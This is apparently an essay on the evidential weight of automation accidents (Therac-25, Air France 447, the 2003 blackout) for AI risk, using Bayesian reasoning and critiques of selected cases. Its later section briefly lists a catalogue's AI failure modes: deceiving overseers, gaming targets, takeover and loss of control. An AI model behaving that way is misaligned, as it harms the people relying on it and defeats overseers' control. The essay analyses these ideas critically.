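# How much historical automation accidents can tell us about AI risk

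## The accidents and the terms needed to weigh them

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite accidents with older automated systems, such as a radiation machine that burned and killed patients in the 1980s, an airliner that fell into the sea after its autopilot disconnected, and a power grid that collapsed while its alarm software was frozen. These are automation accidents, meaning unintended harmful events caused at least partly by a machine or program doing a task that people used to do. It is unclear how much they should change anyone's estimate of the risk from AI.

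It helps to divide each accident into three layers: the technical fault in a component or program, the response of the people at the controls, and the organisational conditions. The organisational conditions include how companies and regulators designed, tested and inspected systems, trained staff and handled complaints. A writer who cites the radiation machine to show that software hides faults is using the technical layer, while one who cites it to show that companies brush off early reports is using the organisational layer. One of these claims could hold for AI even if the other fails.

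### Therac-25, 1985–87

The Therac-25 was a medical linear accelerator that sped up electrons and aimed them at tumours. The state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had the computer-controlled version ready in late 1982, and eleven went into use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six people massive overdoses. No official body investigated. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They cautioned that the documents might contain errors and that they knew little about how AECL had developed its software.

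The machine treated shallow tissue with the electron beam itself, which scanning magnets spread to a safe concentration. For deeper tissue, it converted the electrons into X-rays. This required about 100 times the beam current, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed so much of it. A rotating turntable carried the equipment for both modes. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient. Makers of such accelerators had usually prevented this with interlocks, electromechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the parts are in place. AECL replaced many of these with software checks, though the earlier Therac-20 had kept its interlocks.

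The Therac-25's software ran several tasks concurrently, with shared memory and no real synchronization. This allowed race conditions, which are faults where the result depends on the timing of events. For example, one task could read a value just before another changed it, and the machine would then act on a mixture of old and new settings. Feitelson, in lecture slides on *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, traces the overdoses to race conditions in how the program read the operator's input.

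The best documented case happened on 21 March 1986 at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995) describes it step by step. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip, since most treatments used X-rays. She corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields, a shortcut AECL had added after operators complained that data entry took too long. The screen marked the settings as verified. She turned the beam on, and the machine paused with the message "MALFUNCTION 54" and a reading of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor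 was broken.

Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 rads his doctors had prescribed. The display showed an underdose because the beam had saturated the chambers that measured the dose. He died of complications five months later.

Operators normally continued treatment after a malfunction message. These messages were common, and most had nothing to do with patient safety; a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The manual did not explain the codes, and the operator's instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. The physician who examined the patient suspected nothing worse than an electric shock, and the hospital kept treating people with the machine for the rest of the day.

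AECL's part began earlier. Its 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors, yet it assigned tiny probabilities to the computer choosing a wrong setting. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers blamed a microswitch, although they could not reproduce the failure, and told users that a modification had made the machine safer. That December, a woman treated on a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening of the skin. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction there until later accidents had become clear. In February 1986 AECL wrote to the Yakima hospital that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred, and in March its staff gave Tyler the same two assurances. Tyler put its machine back into service on 7 April, and it overdosed a second patient four days later.

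The case is unusual in that it involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements instead. The programmers built what the specification called for, but the specification had omitted or mishandled some condition. The technical causes of the best-known software accident are therefore rather untypical. Its organisational causes may be more ordinary, since Leveson and Turner thought the manufacturer's mistakes were fairly common in other safety-critical systems.

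### Air France 447, 2009

Flight AF447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the accident from flight recorders that search teams raised from the seabed 23 months after the crash. The report comes from the BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents to improve safety, not to assign blame.

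At 2:10:05, in cruise at about 35,000 feet, the measured airspeeds began to disagree. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that gauge speed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the plane against flying at too steep an angle to the air. The initial fault made the left speed display unreliable for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61 seconds. The engines and control surfaces responded to the pilots throughout.

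The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. The one at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air too steeply to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it. They had noticed the loss of airspeed readings but did not call for the procedure that covers it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognise the stall either. The plane hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone aboard died. The BEA judged that the crew probably never understood that they had faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information.

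The technical and human causes are hard to separate here, so not all of this should be attributed to pilot error. No message in the cockpit stated plainly that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. By design, the system discards its reading of the wing's angle when measured speed falls below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped while the plane was deep in the stall. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, as recovery requires, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

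At the organisational level, the copilots had received no high-altitude training in flying the plane by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. After earlier airspeed losses on the same aircraft types, Airbus and Air France had decided to switch to another model of probe, and mechanics had modified the first plane on 30 May, the day before AF447 took off. The European regulator had studied the icing events, confirmed that the failure was severe, and chosen not to make the new probes mandatory. French inspectors made about 80 checks a year on an airline with 350,000 annual flights. The BEA concluded that feedback between all these parties had been too weak to reveal that crews repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure.

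French courts have since disagreed about which layer carries the responsibility. In 2023 a lower court cleared Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. It found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court reversed this ruling and held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court reasoned that the companies should have dealt sooner with known probe icing and poor pilot training. The legal battle was expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter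 Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The verdict need not contradict the BEA's findings, because the court was deciding guilt and the agency was looking for causes. But the BEA's chain of events consists mostly of what the crew did and failed to do, so someone who knew only the verdict would have a different picture of the accident.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, a blackout hit an area with some 50 million people in the American Midwest and Northeast and in Ontario, and parts of it had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), traced the start to northern Ohio and the utility FirstEnergy.

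FirstEnergy's operators monitored their network through a computer system that collected readings and raised an alarm when a line or a plant left its normal state. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it and overflowed. The system had no way to alert operators that the alarm program had failed, so they stopped receiving alarms without knowing why. At 14:41 the main server failed, and the backup automatically took over its programs, including the stalled alarm program. The backup failed thirteen minutes later. Meanwhile, the rest of the system kept collecting mostly valid measurements, which the operators could have checked by hand if they had known they needed to.

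The computer staff knew something was wrong because the failing servers had paged them. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw from its diagnostics that every process was running, and assumed the problem was solved. But the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not tell the operators about the failure or ask them whether alarms were coming through.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut down while carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring organisations phoned to report trouble, but the operators, whose screens showed nothing wrong, discounted the reports. No operator told the computer staff that the alarms were not working until 15:42. By a few minutes after 16:00, the failures were spreading far beyond Ohio.

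The Task Force attributed the blackout more to institutions than to the program. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, had not studied how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was to unstable voltage, and had no procedure for testing its monitoring tools after a repair. The Midwest ISO, the regional coordinator that should have provided a second check, lacked working analysis software for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had switched off an automatic trigger to fix a problem and forgotten to switch it back on before going to lunch. The industry body that wrote the reliability rules had no power to enforce them.

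The frozen alarm program left the operators unaware that they had to act, but it never disconnected a line. At 15:05, nearly an hour after the program stalled, the grid could still have withstood the loss of any one of more than 800 components. This can accurately be called either a software accident or a tree-trimming accident, depending on which layer one has in mind.

### Odds, rates and evidence

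The evidential weight of a piece of evidence is how far it should move a reasonable person's probability for a claim. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence is irrelevant to the claim, however vivid it is.

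Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising beliefs, is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, writing P(E | H) for the probability of evidence E given claim H,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

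Suppose a buyer is looking at a used car, and one in ten cars of that model and age has a leaking engine seal. The prior odds of a leak are then 1 to 9. The buyer sees an oil spot under the car. Such spots appear under 80 per cent of leaking cars and also under 20 per cent of sound ones, because another car once stood there. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent, so the car is still more likely sound than not. Clean ground would also have been evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or one quarter, which would have lowered the odds to 1 to 36, a probability of just under 3 per cent.

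The "one car in ten" at the start is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a defined class of cases. That class, here cars of the same model and age, is called the reference class. If the buyer had looked at cars used as taxis, the starting odds would have been different, and there is no formula for choosing the right class.

A base rate also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the number of flights, treatments, system-years or other chances for an accident to happen. The Therac-25 shows how much the choice of unit matters. Its six overdoses happened at four hospitals, so more than a third of the eleven machines injured someone. But according to Leveson's 1995 account, the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, so the rate per treatment was one in several thousand or lower. Both figures are correct, but a hospital deciding whether to buy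 the machine would want the rate per machine, while a patient deciding whether to be treated with it would want the rate per treatment.

Suppose the claim is that some AI system will cause a disaster within a given period, and the evidence is that faulty software killed patients in 1986. The likelihood ratio then compares how probable such an accident was if AI will turn out to be very dangerous with how probable it was if AI will not, which is an awkward comparison to make. The same accident can have a quite different ratio for a narrower claim, such as that companies selling AI will dismiss early reports of harm.

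### History as warning and as reassurance

People draw two opposite arguments from the past. One is that skilled people built the systems that failed and wrongly believed they were safe, so people building more powerful systems may be wrong in the same way. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) reasons this way about safety-critical software in general. She calls the overdoses the first of many, notes that similar radiation accidents have continued, and says most of the lessons apply to almost every industry that uses safety-critical devices.

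The other argument starts from survival. Societies have taken in electricity, aviation and computers, each with its accidents and its prophets of ruin, and engineers learned from the accidents. On this view AI is likely to go the same way. A good record can certainly be evidence. Leveson herself relies on one when she praises the US Navy's submarine safety programme: before 1963 the navy lost a submarine every three years on average, and in the 54 years after the programme began it lost none of the submarines the programme covered. At the old pace one would have expected about 18 losses. (Calendar years are a crude measure of exposure, since the number of submarines at sea also matters.)

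A good safety record can also mislead. After the Therac-25 accidents, a medical physicist quoted in Leveson's 1995 account wrote that the field had drawn comfort from decades of accelerator use with hardly any serious radiation accidents, and added, "Perhaps, though we have been spoiled by this success".

The strength of both arguments depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if AI proves safe with how probable it is if AI does not. If ordinary software occasionally kills someone whatever the future of AI, the Therac-25 deaths are about equally probable in either case, so they are weak evidence that AI is dangerous. The absence of AI disasters so far is also weak evidence of safety if only systems more capable than any yet built would cause one, because we would then expect none so far in either case.

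Before March 1986, the Therac-25 at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. A machine that overdoses one patient in 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance of treating 500 patients without harming any, so the record was strong evidence against a fault that common. A machine that overdoses one patient in 5,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 100 per cent for a machine that never overdoses anyone. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the record was very weak evidence against the rarer fault.

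## What a single accident can show

The overdose at Tyler on 21 March 1986 can serve as evidence for four claims. The first, about possibility, is that a computer-controlled treatment machine can kill a patient in this way. The second, about mechanism, is that a particular chain of causes produced the dose and would produce it again. The third, about frequency, is that such overdoses happen at a certain rate. The fourth is a forecast that some future system, perhaps an AI system, will do comparable harm. Writers on AI risk often start with a case that establishes possibility and end with a forecast, which the case supports much less.

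### From possibility to forecast

A single genuine accident refutes any claim that accidents of its kind cannot happen, however confident anyone was beforehand. AECL's letter to the Yakima hospital had made such a claim and given two pages of technical reasons for it. The Tyler overdoses showed that those reasons were wrong.

An accident has to be well documented to serve as an example, though. The woman at Yakima had received an overdose, but for a year her injury established nothing. Leveson and Turner describe how the staff looked for other causes. The slotted trays that block part of the beam might have explained the stripes on her skin, but the hospital had already thrown them away. She slept with a heating pad, so the staff X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes. They settled on "cause unknown" and suspected the machine only after it had overdosed a second patient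 there.

People disagree less often than it seems about whether an AI catastrophe is possible. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent already accepts that one could happen. An old accident that shows only that machines can fail in unexpected ways gives that person little reason to raise the estimate to 2 per cent.

Establishing a mechanism takes more work. Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist at Tyler, did it after the second overdose, when the operator remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. With practice, he could produce Malfunction 54 reliably by editing the prescription fast enough. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him to type quickly, and the company then measured a dose of 25,000 rads. The evidence now went beyond an account of the accident, because Hager had shown that typing speed affected whether the fault occurred.

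AECL later explained the fault to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The program stored the operator's choice of mode and energy in a two-byte shared variable. One task read the low byte and moved the turntable to match. Another task read the high byte and set up the beam, but it stopped reading the variable once the program had marked data entry as complete. If the operator changed X-rays to electrons after that, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed set for X-rays. The software apparently did not check that the two matched.

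None of this shows how often such overdoses happen. Even if we know how many treatments were given, a single overdose gives only a very imprecise estimate of the rate. Suppose a group of hospitals gave 10,000 treatments and had one overdose. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 expected overdoses per 10,000 treatments, so the top of the range is about 220 times the bottom. This interval also assumes that researchers chose the hospitals before knowing what had happened there. If they chose them because of the overdose, the count could not have been zero, and it is even weaker evidence about the rate.

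A forecast also needs a rate and some reason to think that the future system will share the mechanism, meet the conditions that trigger it and lack whatever would stop it. Such reasoning can fail even between machines of the same model. When different clinics simulated the Tyler fault on their Therac-25s, the doses varied enormously because the software had adjusted the starting pulse rate to very different values on different machines. Knowing the fault was therefore not enough to predict the size of an overdose.

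### The Therac-20 comparison

The best evidence about how the Therac-25 failed comes from the earlier Therac-20, which hurt nobody. AECL had built the Therac-20 with a French company, CGR, by adding a computer to an older CGR accelerator, the Sagittaire. According to *Medical Devices*, the computer only made the machine more convenient to use, and the hardware, including its interlocks, could run without it. The software of both machines was developed from a program for the smaller Therac-6, and AECL also reused Therac-20 routines for the Therac-25's electron mode. AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware of the reuse.

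After the second Tyler overdose, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wanted to know whether his Therac-20 could do the same thing. At first he could not reproduce the error. But he had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the machine, fuses and breakers tripped and shut it down. This had happened ever since the centre acquired the machine, sometimes three times a week and sometimes not for months. New students made many kinds of mistakes and edited the settings in unusual ways, and Borger found that certain editing sequences went with the blown fuses. Two months after he started, he traced them to the bug that AECL had found in the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner call the bug "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20, because independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on.

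The bug may have been sufficient to cause an overdose, or it may have caused one only where no independent safeguard stood between the program and the beam. The Tyler overdoses are about equally probable under both explanations, so on their own they provide almost no evidence for one over the other. Chicago provides better evidence because, if the bug had been sufficient, the wrong beam should have come on in front of class after class of students there. Instead, the outcome was what we would expect if the interlocks made the difference.

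The comparison suggests that a machine can run safely for years with a bug like the one at Tyler if something else checks its output, and that removing the check was the more serious mistake. Someone who knew only about Tyler might conclude instead that the programmers should have found the bug. Before anyone died at Tyler, several people had told AECL that the machine needed such a check, so this diagnosis was not made in hindsight. Leveson and Turner report that in September 1985 a consultant hired after the Hamilton overdose recommended an independent check on the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation regulator asked for one in November, and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986, but AECL did not install it.

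The comparison is still only nearly controlled, because the two machines differed in more than their interlocks. The Therac-25 accelerated electrons by a new method, reached higher energies, and relied on its computer from the start, while the older Therac-20 design had a history of clinical use without one. The users also differed, since the Tyler operator triggered the fault by typing fast and the Chicago students by typing clumsily. Without a count of Therac-20 treatments, "no injuries" can't be converted into an injury rate. The shared bug also accounts for only two of the six overdoses, both at Tyler.

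A larger gap is that an interlock stops only the hazards its designers thought of, and only while it works as they intended. *Leçons tirées de l'accident d'un accélérateur linéaire de l'hôpital de Saragosse* (Arranz, 2008) describes an accident with a Sagittaire in Zaragoza, Spain, in December 1990. After the machine stopped producing electrons, the maker's technician got it running again but accidentally disabled the control of the beam's energy. The energy indicator then showed 36 MeV (million electronvolts) whatever the operators selected. The technician told them that the indicator was broken and that they could carry on treating patients. Ten days after treatment resumed, the hospital's physicists checked the beam and found that the indicator had been right. Patients who should have had a 7 MeV beam had received seven times their dose. Arranz counts 25 overexposed patients, of whom 15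 died directly from the radiation, though other counts of the dead are lower.

In Rotterdam in 1988, a patient developed severe burns well outside the treated area after a course on another Sagittaire, although nobody had switched off its interlocks during treatment. Woudstra, Huizenga and van de Poel (1993) tried to recreate the fault in *Possible leakage radiation during malfunctioning of a Sagittaire accelerator*. They shifted one magnet's current and the machine's operating frequency together, which made the machine leak about 400 rads a minute without tripping any interlock, but only because one interlock's threshold was too low. They could not fully reconstruct the accident, so the evidence for their mechanism is weaker than Hager's experimental evidence for his.

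The Therac-20 case therefore supports only the conclusion that independent circuits stopped this particular fault. It doesn't show that hardware made the older machines safe, or that computers made radiotherapy dangerous. The case is also a reason for caution about forecasts. In the summer of 1986, someone who knew about the Tyler deaths, and knew that the Therac-20 contained the same bug, might reasonably have predicted deaths there too, since the two machines shared a manufacturer, a purpose and some of their code. That prediction would have been wrong because the Therac-20's independent circuits stopped the fault.

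### Cases that someone went looking for

What a case can show also depends on how it was chosen. People who think the danger from AI is exaggerated sometimes argue that rulers once feared coffee, which turned out to be fine, so AI probably will too. One critic, who calls this the "coffeepocalypse" argument, finds it baffling because everybody already knew that at least one fear had come to nothing. Anyone who wants the opposite conclusion can cite tobacco or leaded petrol, which people feared too little. Even the coffee example is doubtful, because kings and queens worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did help to organise the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

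The same critic is worried about AI, and he admits that people who share his worry also argue this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI risk, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The critic had taken this as a useful warning against ruling out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Then he noticed that it has the same form as the coffee argument. An expert was wrong to call something impossible, but physicists have also called perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. At most, the Rutherford story refutes the few people who are absolutely certain.

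Both stories are filtered evidence, meaning that they reached people because someone looked for cases favouring one side. This changes the likelihood ratio, because a reader who knows about the search has to consider how likely the searcher was to find a suitable case. That may be close to certain even when each case is rare.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Take a claim with a prior probability of 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. A determined searcher with all of history to choose from would find a supporting case with probability 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. Now suppose instead that someone draws one case at random from a complete list, and that the draw would produce a supporting case with probability 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The posterior odds are

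searched for: 1/9 × 0.99/0.95 ≈ 0.116, a probability of about 10.4 per cent

drawn at random: 1/9 × 0.3/0.1 ≈ 0.333, a probability of 25 per cent.

The reader may see the same accident both times, described in the same words. If the determined searcher had found nothing, that would have been more informative than a success. The likelihood ratio would have been 0.01/0.05, or one fifth, and the probability would have fallen to about 2 per cent.

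In practice nobody knows these probabilities, but it is often possible to judge roughly how hard an example was to find. Examples of software killing people are easy to find, but a pair of machines with the same bug, one lethal and one harmless, is much harder to find on demand. Borger found his pair while checking whether his own machine was dangerous, and he had no thesis to defend. People who retell his discovery may well have one, and newspapers and incident databases filter cases before anyone uses them in an argument.

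### Three uses of an analogy

A case can be useful without being evidence. *Analogy bank for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that readers can mistake an analogy for the main support for an argument, and refers them to Matthew Barnett's post on AI analogies. The warning rests on a distinction between three uses of an analogy: explaining an unfamiliar concept, evoking a picture or a feeling, and serving as one member of a reference class used to estimate a base rate.

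The Therac-25 radiation overdoses can be used to explain a concept, to make a danger memorable, or as evidence of how often such accidents happen. A lecturer can use them to explain race conditions, and the explanation would work just as well if the accidents were fictional. A campaigner can describe the patient struggling off the table while the operator presses the key again, and readers will remember it, but it shouldn't change their estimate of any risk. The case is evidence about frequency only when it is considered with the rest of its reference class, including the unremarkable cases. Someone who compares a trained AI to a hand-reared chimpanzee, which may be charming for years and then maul its owner, could equally well have chosen a golden retriever. Picking the chimpanzee for the feeling it evokes is a small version of searching history for an accident that fits a conclusion.

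Critics of this view reasonably reply that no finished theory of future AI exists, so people who put analogies aside tend to rely on intuition, which is harder to check, and call it extrapolation. An analogy at least exposes the reasoning to criticism and helps people quickly see where they disagree. It is also consistent to accept some comparisons and reject others if the accepted ones are closer in the respects that matter. One critic proposed that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a plausible rival and explain why the first is better. This is good practice, and the Therac-20 is in effect such a rival for the Therac-25. These replies support using analogies to discover and state claims, but an analogy to a single accident is still not a sample.

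*Analogy bank for AI safety* also writes out the form that an argument by analogy takes when it is meant to prove something:

B ⇒ C

A ~ B

therefore A ⇒ C

The sign ~ means "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways". In the post's example, cigarettes are a technology that may do more harm than good, and governments regulate them (B ⇒ C). AI is also such a technology (A ~ B), so governments should regulate AI. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that A ~ B. Writing the argument out is useful mainly because it shows which premise the historical case supports. An accident report can establish that B led to C, but it contains no information about A.

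### From a list of failures to a trend

A list of accidents may seem to show more than a single accident can. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists sixteen AI failures from 1959 to 2016 in a timeline. They include the 1983 warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack, the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, a factory robot that killed a man in 2015 and a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive on Twitter in 2016. The paper finds that the timeline "has an exponential trend" and predicts that AI failures will become more frequent and more severe in proportion to the systems' capability.

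Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's evidence for rising frequency is that ten of the sixteen entries in their timeline fall in 2015 and 2016. But they included only the first occurrence of each kind of failure. A fault that happened once and a fault that happened a million times both count as one entry, so the timeline cannot measure how often AI systems fail. It tracks new kinds of failure, which will multiply whenever companies release new kinds of product. The timeline also doesn't account for how many AI systems were in use. If that number grew faster than the number of failures, systems were becoming more reliable even as entries accumulated. The apparent trend depends on the criteria for inclusion too. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker note that a looser definition could extend the list almost without end.

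The evidence for rising severity is weaker still, too weak to tell from this list alone whether failures were getting worse. Arguably the most dangerous entry is the false nuclear alarm of 1983. The entries for 2016 include a fatal car crash, but also a Go-playing program that lost one game.

The paper also draws a general rule from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." This is true of almost anything. If a device fails with some fixed probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. A device that fails once in a million uses has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in three million. The rule therefore holds for both excellent and terrible devices, and it does not specify how much harm a failure does. The paper has a similar rule for security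 systems, that one which has not failed yet will fail if people wait longer. This is harder to accept because no safety record, however long, could count against it, including the US Navy's 54 years without losing a submarine from its safety programme.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that a general AI would have all the failures of narrow systems and new ones besides, and that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. That may be right, but the argument rests on what such a system could do, and the timeline of past failures makes it neither stronger nor weaker. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, repeats the forecast that the failure rate will rise and presents the list as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. The list has clear value as a start, but a larger count in later years would not confirm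 the forecast unless someone also counted the systems in use.

### A hundred precedents

A more ambitious collection, published in 2026, lists thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong, including takeover by a stronger party, gaming of targets, loss of control through speed, and deception of overseers. It gives historical precedents for each, about a hundred in total, ranging from Cortés's conquest of Mexico to diesel cars rigged to pass emissions tests. Its thesis is that fears about superintelligence follow patterns that already recur in the world, and that the risk of catastrophe is therefore significant.

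That argument has three premises: the events happened and fit the pattern, a particular feature caused them, and superintelligence would have the same feature. Most of the events are well documented, but some do not fit the pattern. Only a handful are automation accidents, and these appear mainly under the heading of speed. One is Air France 447, but its crew had more than four minutes, working controls and a written procedure for the loss of airspeed. They failed to understand the situation, which is a real danger with automation but a different one from speed. Power grid failures are also included. In August 2003, the final cascade moved too fast for operators to respond, but by then the alarm program had been frozen for well over an hour and a half. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software deployment. This refutes the claim that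 people watching an automated system can always step in quickly enough, but it does not show how often they can.

The causal premise is harder to judge because the conquests had several causes. According to the catalogue itself, Cortés exploited resentment among the Aztecs' subject peoples, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war among people already weakened by disease. These cases therefore don't show how much of the outcome was due to superior strategy. Answering that would take a comparison case like the Therac-20, such as a similar expedition that met a healthy and united opponent. The history provides no evidence that superintelligence would share the decisive feature, so that premise needs its own argument.

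The precedents are not independent, so their number makes the collection seem stronger than it is. A hundred independent precedents, each with the likelihood ratio of the determined searcher's find, 0.99/0.95, would together raise a probability of 10 per cent to about 87 per cent. But someone who has already found fifty precedents will find the fifty-first whether the claim is true or false, so the later entries have a ratio close to 1. The catalogue's author also acknowledges extensive help from AI in writing it, which makes the search easier still. With the same help, an optimist could presumably list a hundred fears that came to nothing, and that list should be discounted for the same reason.

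A catalogue can show more than a single case, chiefly about mechanism. The section on hired soldiers who turn on their employers covers Rome's Praetorian Guard, the Janissaries of the Ottoman Empire, the Mamluks in Egypt and the Wagner Group in Russia. The pattern appears under different religions, pay systems and forms of government, so it is less likely to be due to something peculiar to Rome than if the Praetorians were the only case. The Janissaries are particularly informative because they killed a sultan who tried to reform them, even though the sultans had taken them from their families as boys and raised them to depend entirely on the court. A catalogue can also suggest failures that a planner had not considered, and for this purpose it does not matter how the author found them.

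The catalogue of mercenary betrayals cannot show how common betrayal is, because it was compiled by looking for betrayals. It leaves out guards who served quietly for centuries, such as the Pope's Swiss Guard. To estimate a rate, someone would have to list hired forces first and then find out which of them had rebelled.

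## Which accidents get recorded and retold

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended in disaster, without examining similar cases that ended well. A list of hired soldiers who rebelled that leaves out those who served quietly is an example. Arguments from accidents are especially prone to this selection, because an accident is by definition a case that ended badly. Reporters, investigators and database editors select on the outcome simply by doing their jobs, whereas filtered evidence comes from someone who wants to support one side.

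### Choosing cases by how they ended

Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Barbara Geddes (1990) examined the belief that developing countries grow faster when their governments repress labour. The belief rested largely on a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, whose governments had kept unions weak. When she looked at developing countries in general, including slow-growing ones, she found little sign of a link, and many governments had repressed labour without getting extra growth.

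King, Keohane and Verba argue in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994) that if every case in a study has the same outcome, the study can't show what caused it, because the supposed cause may be just as common where the outcome never happened. They add that studies that include some variation but favour extreme outcomes tend to understate the effect of a real cause. Suppose tired crews have worse accidents on average, and a researcher examines only the worst accidents. The rested crews in that sample are there because something else went badly wrong, so their accidents look nearly as bad as those of the tired crews.

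Collier and Mahoney (1996) take these warnings seriously in *Insights and Pitfalls* but object to applying them mechanically. A sample's bias depends on which wider set of cases the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. For example, a researcher asking why planes crash needs to compare crashes with ordinary flights, but one asking why a particular instrument failure sometimes ends in a crash needs to compare those crashes only with other flights that had the same failure.

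George and Bennett (2005), in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*, defend cases chosen for their outcome more directly. Such a case can reveal a causal path that nobody had considered. It can also disprove a supposed requirement, as one crash with a rested crew refutes the claim that only tired crews crash. They favour process tracing, which means following the chain of causes within a single case. Hager did this at Tyler, and he didn't need a sample of safe treatments to show that fast typing led to an overdose, though he would have needed one to estimate how often it did.

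An example from the literature on AI shows what happens when someone takes a rate from a disaster. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, model expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm, times the size of the harm. They apply this to Knight Capital's $440 million trading loss, assuming a 0.9 probability of harm given failure and a maximum exposure of $500 million:

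$440 million ≈ P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million, so P(failure) ≈ 0.98.

Srivastava and Sah conclude that failure was nearly certain each time Knight deployed software, with a probability of 0.98. They get this figure by using $440 million, the loss from the one deployment that went wrong, as the expected loss, which should be an average over all deployments. If Knight had made 999 other deployments without any loss, the average would be $440,000, and the same equation would give a failure probability of about 0.001. They are aware of the general problem, since they warn later in the paper that incident databases favour highly visible events.

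### The airspeed failures before Air France 447

The loss of Air France 447 helps show the effect of selection on the outcome, because its investigators, the BEA, also looked for flights that had the same fault and landed safely. For its final report, the BEA studied thirteen airspeed failures in cruise on Airbus A330s and A340s at five airlines. The autopilot disconnected in all thirteen. Every crew re-engaged it, no plane left its safe range of speeds and angles, and apart from a few deliberate descents, the planes stayed within about 1,000 feet of their cruising altitude.

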